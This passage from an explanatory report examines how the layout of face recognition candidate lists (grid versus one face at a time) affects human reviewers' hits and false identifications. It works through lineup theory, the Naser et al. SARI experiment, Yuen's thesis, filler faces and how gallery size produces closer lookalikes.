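The stopping rule still costs hits, and the cost depends on where the true match is. If the true match is in place k, the reviewer reaches it only after rejecting the k − 1 faces before it, so the hit rate is

0.69 × Φ(1.5)ᵏ⁻¹.

The hit rate is 69% if the match comes first and 49% if it comes sixth. For the blurred photograph described earlier, the two successful algorithms ranked the true match 16th and 42nd, which would give hit rates of 25% and 4%.

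Rotello and Chen found that the two displays gave different results in their simulations only when the one-at-a-time lineup ended at the first "yes". With that rule in place, the same simulated evidence produced separate ROC curves for the grouped and one-at-a-time lineups. As the simulated witnesses became less strict, those in the one-at-a-time lineup identified the culprit more often at first and then less often, because more of them stopped at a filler before reaching the culprit. When Rotello and Chen let the witnesses continue and counted the accepted face with the strongest evidence, the curve looked exactly like the one for grouped display.

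This disadvantage disappears when the search ranks the true match first. The stopping rule then helps, because the reviewer accepts the match before seeing another face that might have looked better. In the table, hits rise from 64% to 69% for six faces and from 41% to 69% for fifty. With good probes, the true match usually ranks first, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's searches. With poor probes, a stopping rule would lose matches further down the list, and a long list is most useful in those cases.

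Position also changes the effect of telling people to be careful, as Ebbesen and Flowe found in their simulations. If the reviewer in this model raises the criterion from 0 to 1.5, hits fall from 98% to 69% when the match comes first but rise from 3% to 49% when it comes sixth, because the reviewer is less likely to stop at one of the first five faces. The best criterion under a stopping rule therefore depends on how good the ranking is, which a reviewer with a blurred probe can't know.

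The rule also changes who is most at risk of a false alarm. On a target-absent list of fifty, a reviewer who stops at the first "yes" would wrongly pick the top candidate 6.7% of the time. If the reviewer looked at everyone and took the strongest match, each candidate's risk would be 1.9%. Guessing could add to the top candidate's risk. In the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, witnesses were more likely to guess the first face than any other, with both displays. Those lineups showed the photographs in random order, whereas a ranked list puts the closest lookalike first.

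### What would have to change for layout to matter

Even without normal curves or independence, the false-alarm rates are equal as long as each face gives the reviewer the same evidence in both displays and the reviewer applies the same criterion to it. If layout changes the false-alarm rate on a target-absent list, it must change the evidence, the criterion, or both.

The actual percentages also depend on two assumptions in the National Academies' fifty-face calculation, that every face is equally likely to cause a false alarm and that the judgements are independent. If six lookalikes had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the false-alarm rate for those six would rise from 34% to 89% per list. A blurred probe may make every candidate look plausible, or none of them, so errors would cluster on some lists. The rate for fifty faces would then be below 97%, but still the same for both displays.

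The model also limits the reviewer to one pick. Without a stopping rule, people often accept several faces, as Mayer and colleagues' participants did in about 40% of one-at-a-time lineups. A police reviewer who did that might send every accepted face for further investigation. A stronger lookalike could then no longer displace the true match, but a single search could bring several innocent people under suspicion.

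Ranking can change the criterion even if the layout stays the same, because reviewers may trust the first few faces and become sceptical of the rest. Layout could also change the criterion if people feel more pressure to say yes when a single face fills the screen. Layout could change the evidence too, by revealing shared features or by affecting how often the reviewer checks a candidate against the probe. Naser and colleagues found fewer of these checks and fewer false alarms with grouped display, so their participants probably weren't getting the same evidence from each face in every layout.

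Grouped display might also reduce false alarms because people skip faces. Someone looking at eight photographs together can dismiss most of them at a glance, while someone who sees them one at a time must decide on each. In the model, a reviewer who seriously considers only ten of the fifty faces has a false-alarm rate of 50% per list, compared with 97% for one who considers them all. Skipping faces is efficient if they are poor matches, but the reviewer will miss the true match if it is among them.

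## Has anyone tested the two displays on a face-search candidate list?

Only one published experiment compares layouts on a simulated police candidate list. Naser and colleagues, from Sapienza University of Rome and the Italian forensic police, copied SARI's screens and tested them on 180 people with no training in comparing faces. They found an overall advantage for grouped display, but it may depend on whether the screen also shows similarity scores. People who saw no scores made the fewest false alarms with one-at-a-time display, as in the classic lineup experiments.

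Each participant worked through ten lists. Before each one, they had five seconds to memorise a target face. They then saw a list of fifty faces, which a face recognition algorithm had ranked from most to least similar, and had to find the target or decide that it wasn't there. Five of the ten lists contained the target. As on SARI, participants could click on any face to see it beside the target, which the researchers call a direct comparison.

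Some participants saw the simultaneous layout, a grid like SARI's eight-face screen. Others saw four faces in a column, a layout that SARI also offers and the researchers call semi-sequential. The rest saw one face per screen, which SARI doesn't offer. A third of the participants saw no similarity percentages, a third saw one with each face, and a third saw the percentages but were told to ignore them. Combining the three layouts with the three percentage conditions made nine groups of 20 people.

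Participants could go back to earlier faces in every layout, so no stopping rule distorted the comparison. In that respect, the experiment isolates the effect of display better than most lineup experiments do.

### Fewer false alarms with the grid

Participants picked someone on 28% of target-absent lists with the grid, 41% with four faces at a time and 40% with one at a time. Each rate comes from 300 lists, five for each of 60 people, so there were about 84 wrong picks with the grid and 120 with one-at-a-time display. Per face, those two displays had wrong-pick rates of about 0.6% and 0.8%.

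After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between 28% and 41% was statistically significant (p = .040) and the difference between 28% and 40% was not (p = .076). That distinction matters little, because gaps of 13 and 12 points are practically the same. Both estimates are also imprecise. Given the variation in the data, the true gap between the grid and one-at-a-time display could plausibly be from 2 to 22 points.

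When the list included the target, participants found it 63% of the time with the grid and 55% of the time with either four faces or one face shown at a time, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .15). They picked a wrong face from 15% of these lists with the grid, 22% with four at a time and 23% with one at a time, which could also be due to chance (p = .16). They picked nobody from the remaining 21% to 23%, depending on the layout.

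With the grid, people chose about as often as with the other layouts when the target was in the list, and less often when it wasn't. That looks like better discriminability, because caution alone should also have reduced choices when the target was present. d′ works out to about 0.9 for the grid and about 0.4 for each of the other two layouts. Accuracy over all ten lists was also highest with the grid, at 67%, compared with 57% for one at a time and 56% for four at a time, and both differences were significant.

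### The lineup pattern returns without scores

The averages hide large differences between the nine groups.

| Similarity scores | Layout | Found the target (target-present lists) | Picked a wrong face (target-present lists) | Picked anyone (target-absent lists) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Grid | 62% | 22% | 31% |
| None | Four at a time | 66% | 16% | 39% |
| None | One at a time | 56% | 19% | 24% |
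| Shown | Grid | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Shown | Four at a time | 43% | 23% | 41% |
| Shown | One at a time | 59% | 22% | 44% |
| Shown, with instruction to ignore | Grid | 68% | 14% | 22% |
| Shown, with instruction to ignore | Four at a time | 57% | 27% | 46% |
| Shown, with instruction to ignore | One at a time | 49% | 29% | 52% |

When no scores were shown, people who saw one face at a time had fewer false alarms than people who saw the grid (24% against 31%) but also fewer hits (56% against 62%). Their d′ was about the same (0.86 against 0.80). This pattern resembles the results of older lineup studies, in which one-at-a-time display mostly made witnesses more cautious.

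With scores on the screen, the order reversed, and one-at-a-time display had more false alarms than the grid (44% against 30%). The gap was widest when participants were told to ignore the scores (52% against 22%), where d′ was −0.08 for one at a time and 1.24 for the grid. The one-at-a-time value is negative because participants picked somebody from a target-absent list slightly more often (52%) than they found the target on a target-present one (49%), and the formula counts only those two rates. They still did much better than someone choosing at random from fifty faces, who would find the target 2% of the time.

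Most of the grid's overall advantage over one-at-a-time display comes from the "ignore" groups. Without them, the difference in false alarms shrinks from 12 points to between 3 and 4. Each group saw only 100 target-absent lists in total, and people varied widely, so the 7-point difference without scores and the 14-point difference with them could easily be chance. The 30-point difference under the "ignore" instruction is much harder to explain by chance, although it stands out partly because it is the largest of many possible comparisons.

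Naser and colleagues also tested whether the effect of layout on false alarms depended on the score condition, and the result was not statistically significant (p = .080). The experiment was slightly too small for this test. The researchers chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. By the standard formula, 180 people are enough to detect an effect of layout alone, but an interaction of the same size requires about 195.

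The reversal is a hypothesis, but it would explain why this experiment and the classic lineup studies seem to disagree. One-at-a-time display might make people more cautious when they see only faces, as eyewitnesses do in a lineup, and less cautious when each face comes with a number that seems to support a match.

The groups most relevant to SARI's operators saw scores and were not told to ignore them. In those groups, the grid did better on both measures, with 60% hits and 30% false alarms, compared with 43% hits and 41% false alarms for four at a time. With 20 people in each group, neither difference is reliable by itself.

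The four-face layout's overall false-alarm rate was no better than that of one-at-a-time display, and in the groups without scores it was the highest of the three. This is also hard to explain if seeing more faces together steadily improves judgement, because the four-face layout should then fall between the other two. The layouts also differed in more than the number of faces, since one screen was a grid and the other a column that participants scrolled through.

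### How much of the task was memory?

Naser and colleagues call their task face matching and suggest that this is why their results differ from those of lineup studies. But participants first memorised the target and could see it again only by clicking on a candidate, which they seldom did. Over all ten lists, they made an average of 19 direct comparisons when using the grid, 22 when seeing four faces at a time and 33 when seeing one at a time, or about two or three for every fifty faces. They judged the other faces from memory, although that memory was at most a few minutes old and every click refreshed it.

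The experiment is therefore between a lineup and the work of a reviewer who has the probe on screen throughout. If seeing several faces together helps people remember which features matter, the benefit could be smaller for a reviewer who can look at the probe again.

Participants also had a time limit of three and a half minutes per list, or 4.2 seconds per face. They didn't know exactly how long they had, but the experimenter stopped them when the time ran out. People in the one-at-a-time groups had to use some of that time to move through fifty separate screens. Police operators don't usually work to a strict limit like this.

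The published results don't show how often time ran out or how the researchers scored unfinished lists. If they counted an unfinished list as picking nobody, running out of time would reduce both hits and false alarms. The time limit could then partly explain the cautious pattern in the one-at-a-time group without scores. But time pressure might also have pushed some people into a hasty choice, which would make one-at-a-time display look worse than it is.

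### What else was on the screen

Naser and colleagues describe a grid of eight faces in the abstract but six in the procedure, in two rows of three. A list of fifty would take seven screens at eight faces per screen and nine at six.

The size of a grid can affect how well people find things. *Evaluating Keyframe Layouts for Visual Known-Item Search in Homogeneous Collections* (2025) tested people searching for a particular picture, not a face, among many similar ones. With one of the four-column layouts, they gave up on a picture that was present about a quarter as often as they did with sorted eight-column layouts. They rarely submitted a wrong picture with any layout, perhaps because they could compare each candidate directly with the target. Nobody knows whether displays of six and eight faces differ in a similar way, but a police force can't copy the better layout without knowing which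 one it was.

The researchers also combined photographs from a University of Texas at Dallas database with AI-generated faces, each derived from a picture of a real person. They state that every target was real except one, which came from the Dallas database. This can't be right as written, because that database contains photographs of real people.

They also leave out where the true match ranked on each list, and whether it was the photograph participants had studied or another picture of the same person. Both details affect the task's difficulty, because recognising the same photograph is much easier than recognising the person in a new one, and a match in first place is easier to find than one in 40th.

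All the faces were of White adults, which controlled for the difficulty many people have with faces of other races, but real reviewers face that difficulty. The target was present on half the lists, while most of Police Scotland's searches produce no match or lead. Boudry, Nador and Ramon found in *Determinants of Face Recognition* that how often a target appears affects people's recognition decisions, and that the effect persists after the frequency changes. A reviewer used to finding nobody may therefore need more convincing that a face matches than a participant who has just found two targets in four lists.

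It is also unclear whether trained reviewers would respond to layout in the same way. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that, on a test modelled on passport officers' work with candidate lists, students scored 46%, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognisers (people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces) 76%. A layout that helps students might help examiners less, since they already compare faces feature by feature, or it might help them more. Naser and colleagues chose untrained participants partly because most operators aren't experts in face matching either. That is a fair reason, but police officers still differ from untrained volunteers with nothing at stake.

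### Why more comparisons went with more errors

Participants who made more direct comparisons picked more wrong faces. The correlation was weak (r = 0.22), so the number of comparisons accounts for about 5% of the variation in wrong picks. A reader could still conclude that looking at the probe and a candidate side by side makes people less accurate, which would be alarming because side-by-side comparison is the core of a reviewer's job.

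Differences between the groups could have produced much of this correlation. Under the "ignore" instruction, people who saw one face at a time made an average of 47 comparisons and had the highest false-alarm rate of any group, while those who saw the grid made 11 and had the lowest. Naser and colleagues calculated the correlation across all participants, so it could appear even if comparisons had no effect on accuracy within any group. Yet in the abstract they link comparisons to wrong picks specifically for people using the grid, although they report no separate correlation for those people.

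Difficulty is another possible cause. Someone who recognises the target straight away has little reason to check other faces, while someone who can't find it may open several comparisons and eventually choose a lookalike. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* found a similar pattern on candidate lists, where correct answers tended to come quickly and error-prone guesses followed an unsuccessful search. Poor memory for the target would also cause more checking and more mistakes.

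To find out whether the comparisons themselves do harm, researchers would have to control how many each participant makes. For instance, they could require some participants to compare every plausible candidate with the target and allow others only a few comparisons. Until someone does that, these results give police no reason to discourage comparisons.

### A similar result from 2001

Naser and colleagues write that nobody had previously studied how layout affects accuracy in this kind of system. An older experiment, reported in Stewart and McAllister's *One-at-a-time versus grouped presentation of mug book pictures* (2001), comes close. Eyewitnesses to a simulated crime looked for the perpetrator among 208 police-style photographs, shown either singly or twelve to a page. In half of the mug books, a facial recognition algorithm had arranged the pictures by similarity to the perpetrator.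 The witnesses made significantly more false identifications when they saw the pictures one at a time, which surprised researchers who expected the same result as in lineups.

The eyewitnesses worked from memory, without a probe image to compare. Naser and colleagues' participants also relied heavily on memory, so the two experiments are more alike than the labels "eyewitness" and "reviewer" suggest. Both used long sets of faces in which people could make many errors, and the results of both favoured grouped display.

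*Mugshot Group Size Affects Eyewitness Mugshot Selections* (Thompson, Zamojski and Colangelo, 2010), a follow-up study, suggests a reason for the mug-book result. The researchers showed 96 students a 12-second video of a woman stealing a wallet and later asked them to look through 180 photographs, with 3, 6 or 12 on each screen. The students could select as many people as they liked, but 83% never chose more than one from the same screen, a pattern the researchers call the one-or-none rule. Someone who follows this rule can select only one face from a page of twelve, but could select all twelve if they appeared one at a time.

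The earlier experiment fits this explanation well. When Stewart and McAllister showed witnesses twelve pictures to a page, 88% selected no more than one from any page. Of those who saw the pictures one at a time, only 19% selected no more than one from each run of twelve. Witnesses who saw single pictures selected about 7% of the first 132, compared with 2.5% for those who saw full pages, but the two rates were close by the end of the book.

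The follow-up's results were less clear. Students who saw three pictures at a time chose significantly more wrong people than those who saw six, but not significantly more than those who saw twelve. They found the thief least often with twelve to a screen, though that difference could be due to chance. Of the 96 students, 65 chose the same innocent woman, more than the 53 who chose the thief. About two-thirds chose her regardless of how many pictures were on the screen. A candidate list consists of lookalikes, so it could include several innocent people who are as easily mistaken for the culprit.

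However, the one-or-none rule can't explain the result from Rome, because Naser and colleagues counted at most one pick per list. A single wrong pick made the whole list a false alarm, so preventing further picks from the same screen would not reduce false alarms. The rule could matter more in practice, where a reviewer might forward several candidates for investigation. A grid might then put fewer innocent people under suspicion, but it could also make the reviewer miss the true match when it shares a screen with someone who looks more like the probe.

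The time limit of 4.2 seconds in Rome was probably enough for a first look at every face, since the students in the follow-up took between 1.1 and 1.3 seconds per photograph. It may not have been enough for people who kept stopping to compare faces, and lookalikes take longer to reject than the unfiltered faces in a mug book.

### Where the conclusions go too far

Naser and colleagues write that their data "clearly show" the simultaneous layout to be the best for reducing false identifications, and present the results as a new standard for designing these systems. Their overall averages do favour that layout, but "clearly" is too strong because one of the two comparisons was not statistically significant and the layouts ranked differently in the groups without scores. The improvement in correct rejections on target-absent lists isn't additional evidence, because each false alarm avoided on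 those lists is counted as a correct rejection.

They also conclude that telling operators to ignore similarity scores is "psychologically untenable" because it takes more effort and makes people less accurate. The results for the one-at-a-time groups fit that conclusion, but grid users who received the instruction made the fewest comparisons and had the best hit and false-alarm rates in the experiment. Score condition had no significant overall effect on accuracy, so the tables can't show that the instruction helped grid users, but they don't support a general warning against it.

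In their discussion, they write that this instruction made people more cautious and encouraged a more accurate strategy, but also that it overloaded people and led to more false alarms. These accounts are incompatible, because caution should have reduced false alarms. In fact, people in the one-at-a-time "ignore" group picked someone from more than half of the target-absent lists.

The researchers also contradict themselves about lineup research. In the introduction, they correctly explain that simultaneous display is supposed to encourage relative judgement and that false alarms were lower with sequential display. But in the discussion, they claim earlier research found that simultaneous display limits relative judgement. They wrongly cite the 2001 lineup meta-analysis as evidence of fewer false positives with simultaneous display, then a few sentences later correctly describe their own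 results as inconsistent with it.

Naser and colleagues also wrongly claim that no previous study had tested how accurately people match faces when using these systems. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* did so in 2015, and they cite it. These mistakes don't change the numbers in the tables, but a police force shouldn't use the discussion as a guide to what lineup research found.

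### No second test yet

Nobody appears to have published a replication or a detailed response in the eight months since the experiment came out. Newer work on related tasks doesn't compare the two displays. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) asked untrained volunteers to rate, on a seven-point scale, how certain they were that each of twelve pairs of faces showed the same person or different people. They saw each pair separately, so this study can't show whether a grid would have helped. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews earlier research on people checking candidate lists, but those studies examined reviewers' accuracy and the length of the list, not its layout. Yuen (2024), in *Face Matching Lineups*, explored adding known-innocent fillers when someone has to identify a person from video. This would make some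 wrong picks recognisable, but it doesn't involve rearranging a ranked list.

A useful second test would keep the probe on screen, remove the time limit and include people who do this work. If one-at-a-time display really reduces false alarms from 31% to 24% when there are no scores, the test would also need about 270 people in each group, compared with the 20 that Naser and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

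## Is one-at-a-time comparison better when the wanted face stays in view?

Several explanations for the lineup effect depend on memory, so the effect could shrink when the probe stays on screen. A reviewer can compare each candidate directly with the probe in any layout, so one-at-a-time display may no longer be needed to encourage absolute judgements. If grouped display helps people remember which features matter, that benefit could shrink too.

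In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recommend viewing candidates one at a time so that users don't simply choose whoever looks most like the probe. They cite the 2011 lineup meta-analysis in support, but their experiment showed all three candidates on one page, so it didn't test the advice.

### Matching was about as hard as remembering

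In *Matching Faces to Photographs* (2008), Megreya and Burton measured how much better people do when they don't have to remember a face. The targets were 36 young Egyptian men. In the memory task, students looked at a video still of a man for 30 seconds, waited five seconds and then tried to find him among ten photographs. In the matching task, other students saw the still and the ten photographs together, with no time limit. A third group saw the still beside a single photograph and decided whether the two showed the same man. The target was present on half the trials in every task, and the pictures were clear, front-facing and taken on the same day.

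| Task | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ten photographs, from memory | 62% | 21% |
| Ten photographs, still in view | 71% | 38% |
| One photograph, still in view | 85% | 16% |

Overall accuracy with ten photographs was 71% from memory and 67% with the still in view. Students who could see the still found the target more often, but they also made almost twice as many false alarms. The d′ formula, which is only a rough guide for arrays, gives 1.1 from memory and 0.9 with the still in view. So keeping the still in view seems mainly to have made students more willing to choose. Even when the right man was among the ten, they picked somebody else 15% of the time. Other students compared the photographs with the man himself, who stood beside the screen, and did no better.

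These results mean that a reviewer still has a hard task even with the probe on screen. In the experiment from Rome, keeping the target on screen might have raised false alarms in every layout. The results don't show that relying on memory is harmless in a lineup, because most eyewitnesses' memories are much older than the five-second-old memories tested here.

In 2006, Megreya and Burton offered a reason for the difficulty. People who were good at matching unfamiliar faces also tended to be good at matching them upside down, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, according to *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*. Their performance with upright familiar faces was largely unrelated to how well they matched unfamiliar ones. Megreya and Burton took this to mean that people compare unfamiliar faces to some degree as images, rather than recognising the person as they would a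 friend.

### A pair is not a list

The single pairs produced more hits and fewer false alarms than the arrays, but that advantage may not hold for a list of candidates shown one at a time, because each wrong face is another chance for a false alarm. If each of ten wrong faces had an independent 16% chance of being accepted, the reviewer would accept at least one on 82% of target-absent lists, more than double the 38% for the arrays. The 82% could be too high, because Megreya and Burton don't explain how they chose the wrong face for each pair. If they usually chose a close lookalike, the other nine faces would be easier to reject.

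Yuen made a better-controlled comparison in a 2024 master's thesis, which doesn't appear to have a journal version. Each of 541 students judged 14 single pairs and 14 six-face arrays, with no time limit and with a slightly blurred still from a mock crime video always in view. The wanted person was present on half the trials of each kind. Yuen rotated all six faces from each target-absent array through the single pairs, so the wrong faces were equally difficult in both tasks.

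Students matched 83% of same-person pairs and wrongly matched 20% of different-person pairs. With the arrays, they found the wanted person 65% of the time and picked somebody from 59% of the arrays without that person. Both tasks may have been slightly too easy, because the photographs of the wanted people came from one database and those of the wrong people from another. Yuen tried to hide the difference by matching the image quality and removing clothes and backgrounds.

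If the false alarm rate is 20% per pair and the six decisions are independent, there would be at least one false alarm on 74% (1 − 0.8⁶) of lists that don't include the wanted person. A stopping rule would also lower the 83% hit rate. The second row of this table is calculated from the single-pair results, assuming the wanted person is equally likely to be in any of the six places.

| Procedure | Hits | False alarms |
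|---|---|---|
| One pair, measured | 83% | 20% |
| Six pairs in a row, stopping at the first "yes", calculated | 51% | 74% |
| Six faces together, measured | 65% | 59% |

Grouped display now does better on both measures. A reviewer who checked all six faces and accepted every one that seemed to match would keep the 83% hit rate, but would also accept an average of one innocent person per target-present list. On target-absent lists, the average would be 1.2, compared with 0.59 for the array, where students could pick only one face. These averages assume that people accept a face as readily in a list as in an isolated pair, but they don't require the decisions to be independent.

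### Why independence is doubtful

Some people make far more mistakes than others. When Megreya and Burton's students compared a man standing in front of them with ten photographs, individual false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 72%. This variation lowers the average chance of at least one wrong acceptance on a list, because the errors are concentrated in the lists of the least accurate people. For instance, if half of Yuen's students had wrongly accepted 10% of pairs and the other half 30%, the average would still be 20%, but the chance for a list of six faces would be 68% instead of 74%.

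Some wrong faces are also easier to reject than others. *Understanding face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2022) found a strong link between how similar two faces look and how accurately people match them. For the same average error rate, differences among the faces on a list raise the chance of accepting at least one wrong face. If students accepted three of the six wrong faces 40% of the time and never accepted the other three, the average would again be 20%, but the chance of accepting at least one would be 78%.

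People may also judge a face differently when they know it belongs to a list. Half of Yuen's single pairs showed the same person, but in six-face lists that include the wanted person half the time, only one comparison in twelve would be a match. Someone who knows that at most one face can be right will probably require a closer resemblance, particularly after accepting another face.

Slightly more caution from the students would remove the difference in false alarms between the two displays. If they wrongly accepted 14% of pairs instead of 20%, six independent decisions would produce a false alarm on 59% of target-absent lists, the same rate as with the array. Yuen's results therefore can't establish that showing the faces one after another would cause more false alarms than showing them together.

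### Did seeing the faces together help?

We can test whether the array changed how well Yuen's students told faces apart by using the earlier decision rule for grouped display, in which people pick the strongest match if it exceeds their criterion. The single-pair results give a d′ of 1.80. Suppose students judged each face in the array equally well, but used the slightly stricter criterion that produces 59% false alarms. The table compares the rule's predictions for target-present arrays with the actual results.

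| Response to a target-present array | Predicted from single pairs | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the wanted person | 65% | 65% |
| Picked a wrong face | 24% | 22% |
| Picked nobody | 11% | 13% |

The model fits surprisingly well, given that it treats all students as alike and all wrong faces as alike. The fit suggests that students judged the faces about equally well in both tasks, and that hits fell from 83% to 65% because students had more faces to choose from and were a little more cautious. The results show no sign of the benefit that diagnostic feature detection theory predicts.

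For Megreya and Burton's ten-face arrays, the same calculation predicts a hit rate of 58%, but the students achieved 71%. Seeing the photographs together may have helped them, though different students did the two tasks, and unusually difficult pairs would also make the prediction too low. Neither experiment suggests that people judge faces better one at a time when the wanted face is in view, but neither tested the same list both ways.

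Yuen's own ROC analysis seems to contradict this, because discrimination was better with single pairs. The area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing, was 0.85 for pairs and 0.79 for arrays. But this analysis measures how well the procedure separates guilty suspects from innocent ones when each array contains one suspect. A student who picks a filler reveals little about how closely the suspect resembled the person in the still.

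Yuen recovered some of that information with a "rule-out" procedure. After choosing, students rated their confidence that each remaining person was not the one in the still. Using these ratings raised the area to 0.83, close to the figure for single pairs. Much of the array's disadvantage therefore came from recording only one choice. Police could ask reviewers for similar ratings with any layout, though rating fifty candidates would take much longer than rating six.

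### What known-innocent faces do

To find out whether fillers protect a suspect, Yuen told the students that each array contained a suspect, but didn't designate one in the target-absent arrays. Yuen therefore estimated the risk to an innocent suspect in three ways.

If all six people are suspects, every wrong pick falls on a suspect, and the rate is 59%. If there is one suspect and the array is perfectly fair, the rate is one-sixth of that, or about 10%. The third estimate allows for unfair arrays by dividing the false-alarm rate by the "effective size", the number of faces that are plausible choices. The effective size averaged only 2.9 out of six, and the resulting estimate was 23%.

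| Procedure | Innocent suspects identified | Share of identified suspects who were guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | 20% | 82% |
| Array, all six are suspects | 59% | 54% |
| Array, one suspect among the plausible faces | 23% | 74% |
| Array, one suspect and perfectly fair | 10% | 85% |

The array protects an innocent suspect better than a single pair only in the last row, where five of the six people are fillers known to be innocent and all six are equally plausible. Even then, students correctly picked nobody from only 41% of target-absent arrays, compared with 80% of non-matching pairs. The fillers protected the suspect by attracting most of the wrong picks. They also drew some picks away from guilty suspects. Identifications of guilty suspects fell by 18 points, compared with 10 points for innocent suspects.

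Every face on a candidate list is treated as a suspect. Stewart and Kukucka, quoting Wixted and Wells, compare such a list to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Relying on confident reviewers wouldn't solve the problem. When students were at least 90% confident in an identification, they were right 90% of the time with single pairs but only 71% of the time with arrays scored as if every face were a suspect.

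Yuen also rescored earlier ten-face experiments to show how much fillers could help, but used the wrong false-alarm rate for Megreya and Burton's matching task. The thesis gives 21%, which was the rate for their memory task. The correct rate is 38%. With all ten men treated as suspects, this correction lowers the share of those identified who would be guilty from 77% to about 65%.

### Could police add fillers to a candidate list?

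Stewart and Kukucka propose adding known-innocent faces to candidate lists, such as those of similar-looking people who died before the crime. Police could use how often reviewers pick these faces to estimate the error rate in real cases and to find reviewers who are wrong unusually often.

The idea has a precedent in fingerprint analysis, where examiners usually compare a print from the crime scene with the suspect's print alone. In the filler-control method, described in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, they also receive at least one print known not to match, and must decide whether any of them matches. According to Yuen, a 2018 test by Quigley-McBride and Wells found that this reduced false alarms against suspects and slightly reduced hits. As in Yuen's own experiment, false alarms fell because some of the wrong matches were to fillers instead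 of suspects, not because people became better at rejecting wrong matches.

A candidate list would need an impractical number of fillers to protect innocent people as well as a lineup does. A six-photo lineup has five fillers for each suspect, so a list of fifty candidates would need 250. If police added only ten, and everyone on the list were equally plausible, only one wrong pick in six would fall on a filler. Ten fillers could still be enough to measure errors. If reviewers picked a filler in 5% of target-absent searches, police could infer, on the same assumption, that they picked an innocent candidate in about another 25%.

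That inference fails if the fillers are easy to reject, and plausible ones are hard to find. Fillers from a collection smaller than the gallery will usually resemble the probe less than the candidates do. Yuen's arrays came from an earlier project whose research assistants had tried to make them fair, but the arrays still had only about three plausible faces on average.

Yuen reports a suggestion from Gary Wells that police could run the probe through a face-search system in another region. The results would be close lookalikes who are presumably innocent because they were elsewhere during the crime. But people travel, so the search might return the culprit, and police would have to check where each person was at the time before using their photo as a filler. Photos of people who died before the crime would be safer, but there are fewer to search and they may look dated.

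Fillers might be more practical after the first reviewer has chosen a candidate. Yuen suggests mixing the candidate's photograph with fillers and showing them to a second examiner without revealing which one the first reviewer chose. That choice is obvious when only one photograph appears beside the probe. This method would need only a handful of fillers for each case. Yuen expects fillers to help more in real investigations than in the experiment, because examiners who know about other evidence against a suspect may be too ready to see a match.

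The fillers would still have to be convincing. An innocent candidate who reaches this stage has been selected by the software and then by a reviewer, so they probably look more like the probe than most fillers do. Yuen's estimate of 23% may therefore be more realistic than 10%, and it is slightly worse than the 20% for showing the candidate alone.

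## What changes when software chooses the faces?

A face search looks through millions of people for the few who most resemble the probe, so the wrong faces it returns are the ones a reviewer is most likely to mistake for a match. Better software and larger galleries both tend to make these wrong faces look more like the probe.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* measured how well people catch such mistakes. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on clear photographs of about 2,000 people to find pairs of different people whom the software would wrongly match. They sorted these false matches by how strict a security setting each could pass. The least similar pairs could pass a setting that wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people, and the most similar could pass one that wrongly matches 1 in 100,000.

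For each algorithm, the researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each of three ranges and added three genuine pairs. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged one algorithm's twelve pairs without seeing any scores. They wrongly answered "same person" for 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest range, about 10% in the middle range and 21% in the highest. They recognised 67% of the genuine pairs.

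The paper's discussion overstates this result by describing the detection of false matches as dropping by more than half. Detection fell only from about 91% to 79%, while errors more than doubled. The researchers also conclude that volunteers were less cautious with the most similar pairs. But they used the same genuine pairs to calculate caution in all three ranges, so any rise in false alarms automatically made the volunteers look less cautious. The simpler explanation is that the faces were more alike, which is consistent with d′ falling from 1.81 in the lowest range to 1.24 in the highest.

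Volunteers also accepted false matches from some algorithms more often than from others, although the algorithms were about equally accurate by the usual technical measures. This table shows the rates, calculated from the published d′ and criterion values.

| Algorithm | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
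| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

A police force that chose algorithm C over A might therefore leave its reviewers with mistakes that are harder to catch. However, each figure in the table depends on only three pairs of faces, so even with hundreds of volunteers, one unusually convincing pair could account for much of the difference.

Stricter settings still reduce the total number of false matches that reviewers accept, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the ones they see. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. At a setting of 1 in 1,000, it would pass 1,000 false matches to reviewers, who would accept about 90 of them at the rates above. At a setting of 1 in 100,000, it would pass only 10, and reviewers would accept two or three.

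### Why larger galleries find closer lookalikes

A search without a threshold doesn't offer this protection, because it fills the list however weak the matches are. The size of the gallery then determines how selective the search is. If SARI returns the closest 50 of 10 million faces, that is 1 in 200,000. This falls within the highest range the volunteers judged, so all 50 could be about as hard to reject as the pairs that people wrongly accepted 21% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers saw clear photographs and the researchers deliberately chose the hardest pairs in each range.

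*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* measured this effect directly. The researchers searched police mugshots for people whose own photographs they had removed, and recorded the similarity score the software gave the closest wrong face. On a scale where identical templates score 1, the average was 0.18 for a gallery of 500 images, 0.25 for 5,000 and 0.41 for 24,000. They searched for no more than eight people, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the mugshot collection, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain. The direction agrees with earlier work reviewed in the paper, which found that the scores of the best wrong matches rise as a gallery grows, while the scores of true matches stay about the same.

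A search becomes harder as the gallery includes more people from the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men harder but barely affects searches for women. A gallery with a disproportionate number of people from one group will therefore tend to produce closer lookalikes for innocent members of that group.

### What older software did to reviewers

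*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) was the first published test of how people perform on candidate lists from a working system. The researchers used the software with which Australia's passport office checked for people applying under a second name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned eight faces. The researchers included an older photograph of the applicant in half the lists and randomized the order of the faces. Participants could see the applicant's new photograph while they examined the list.

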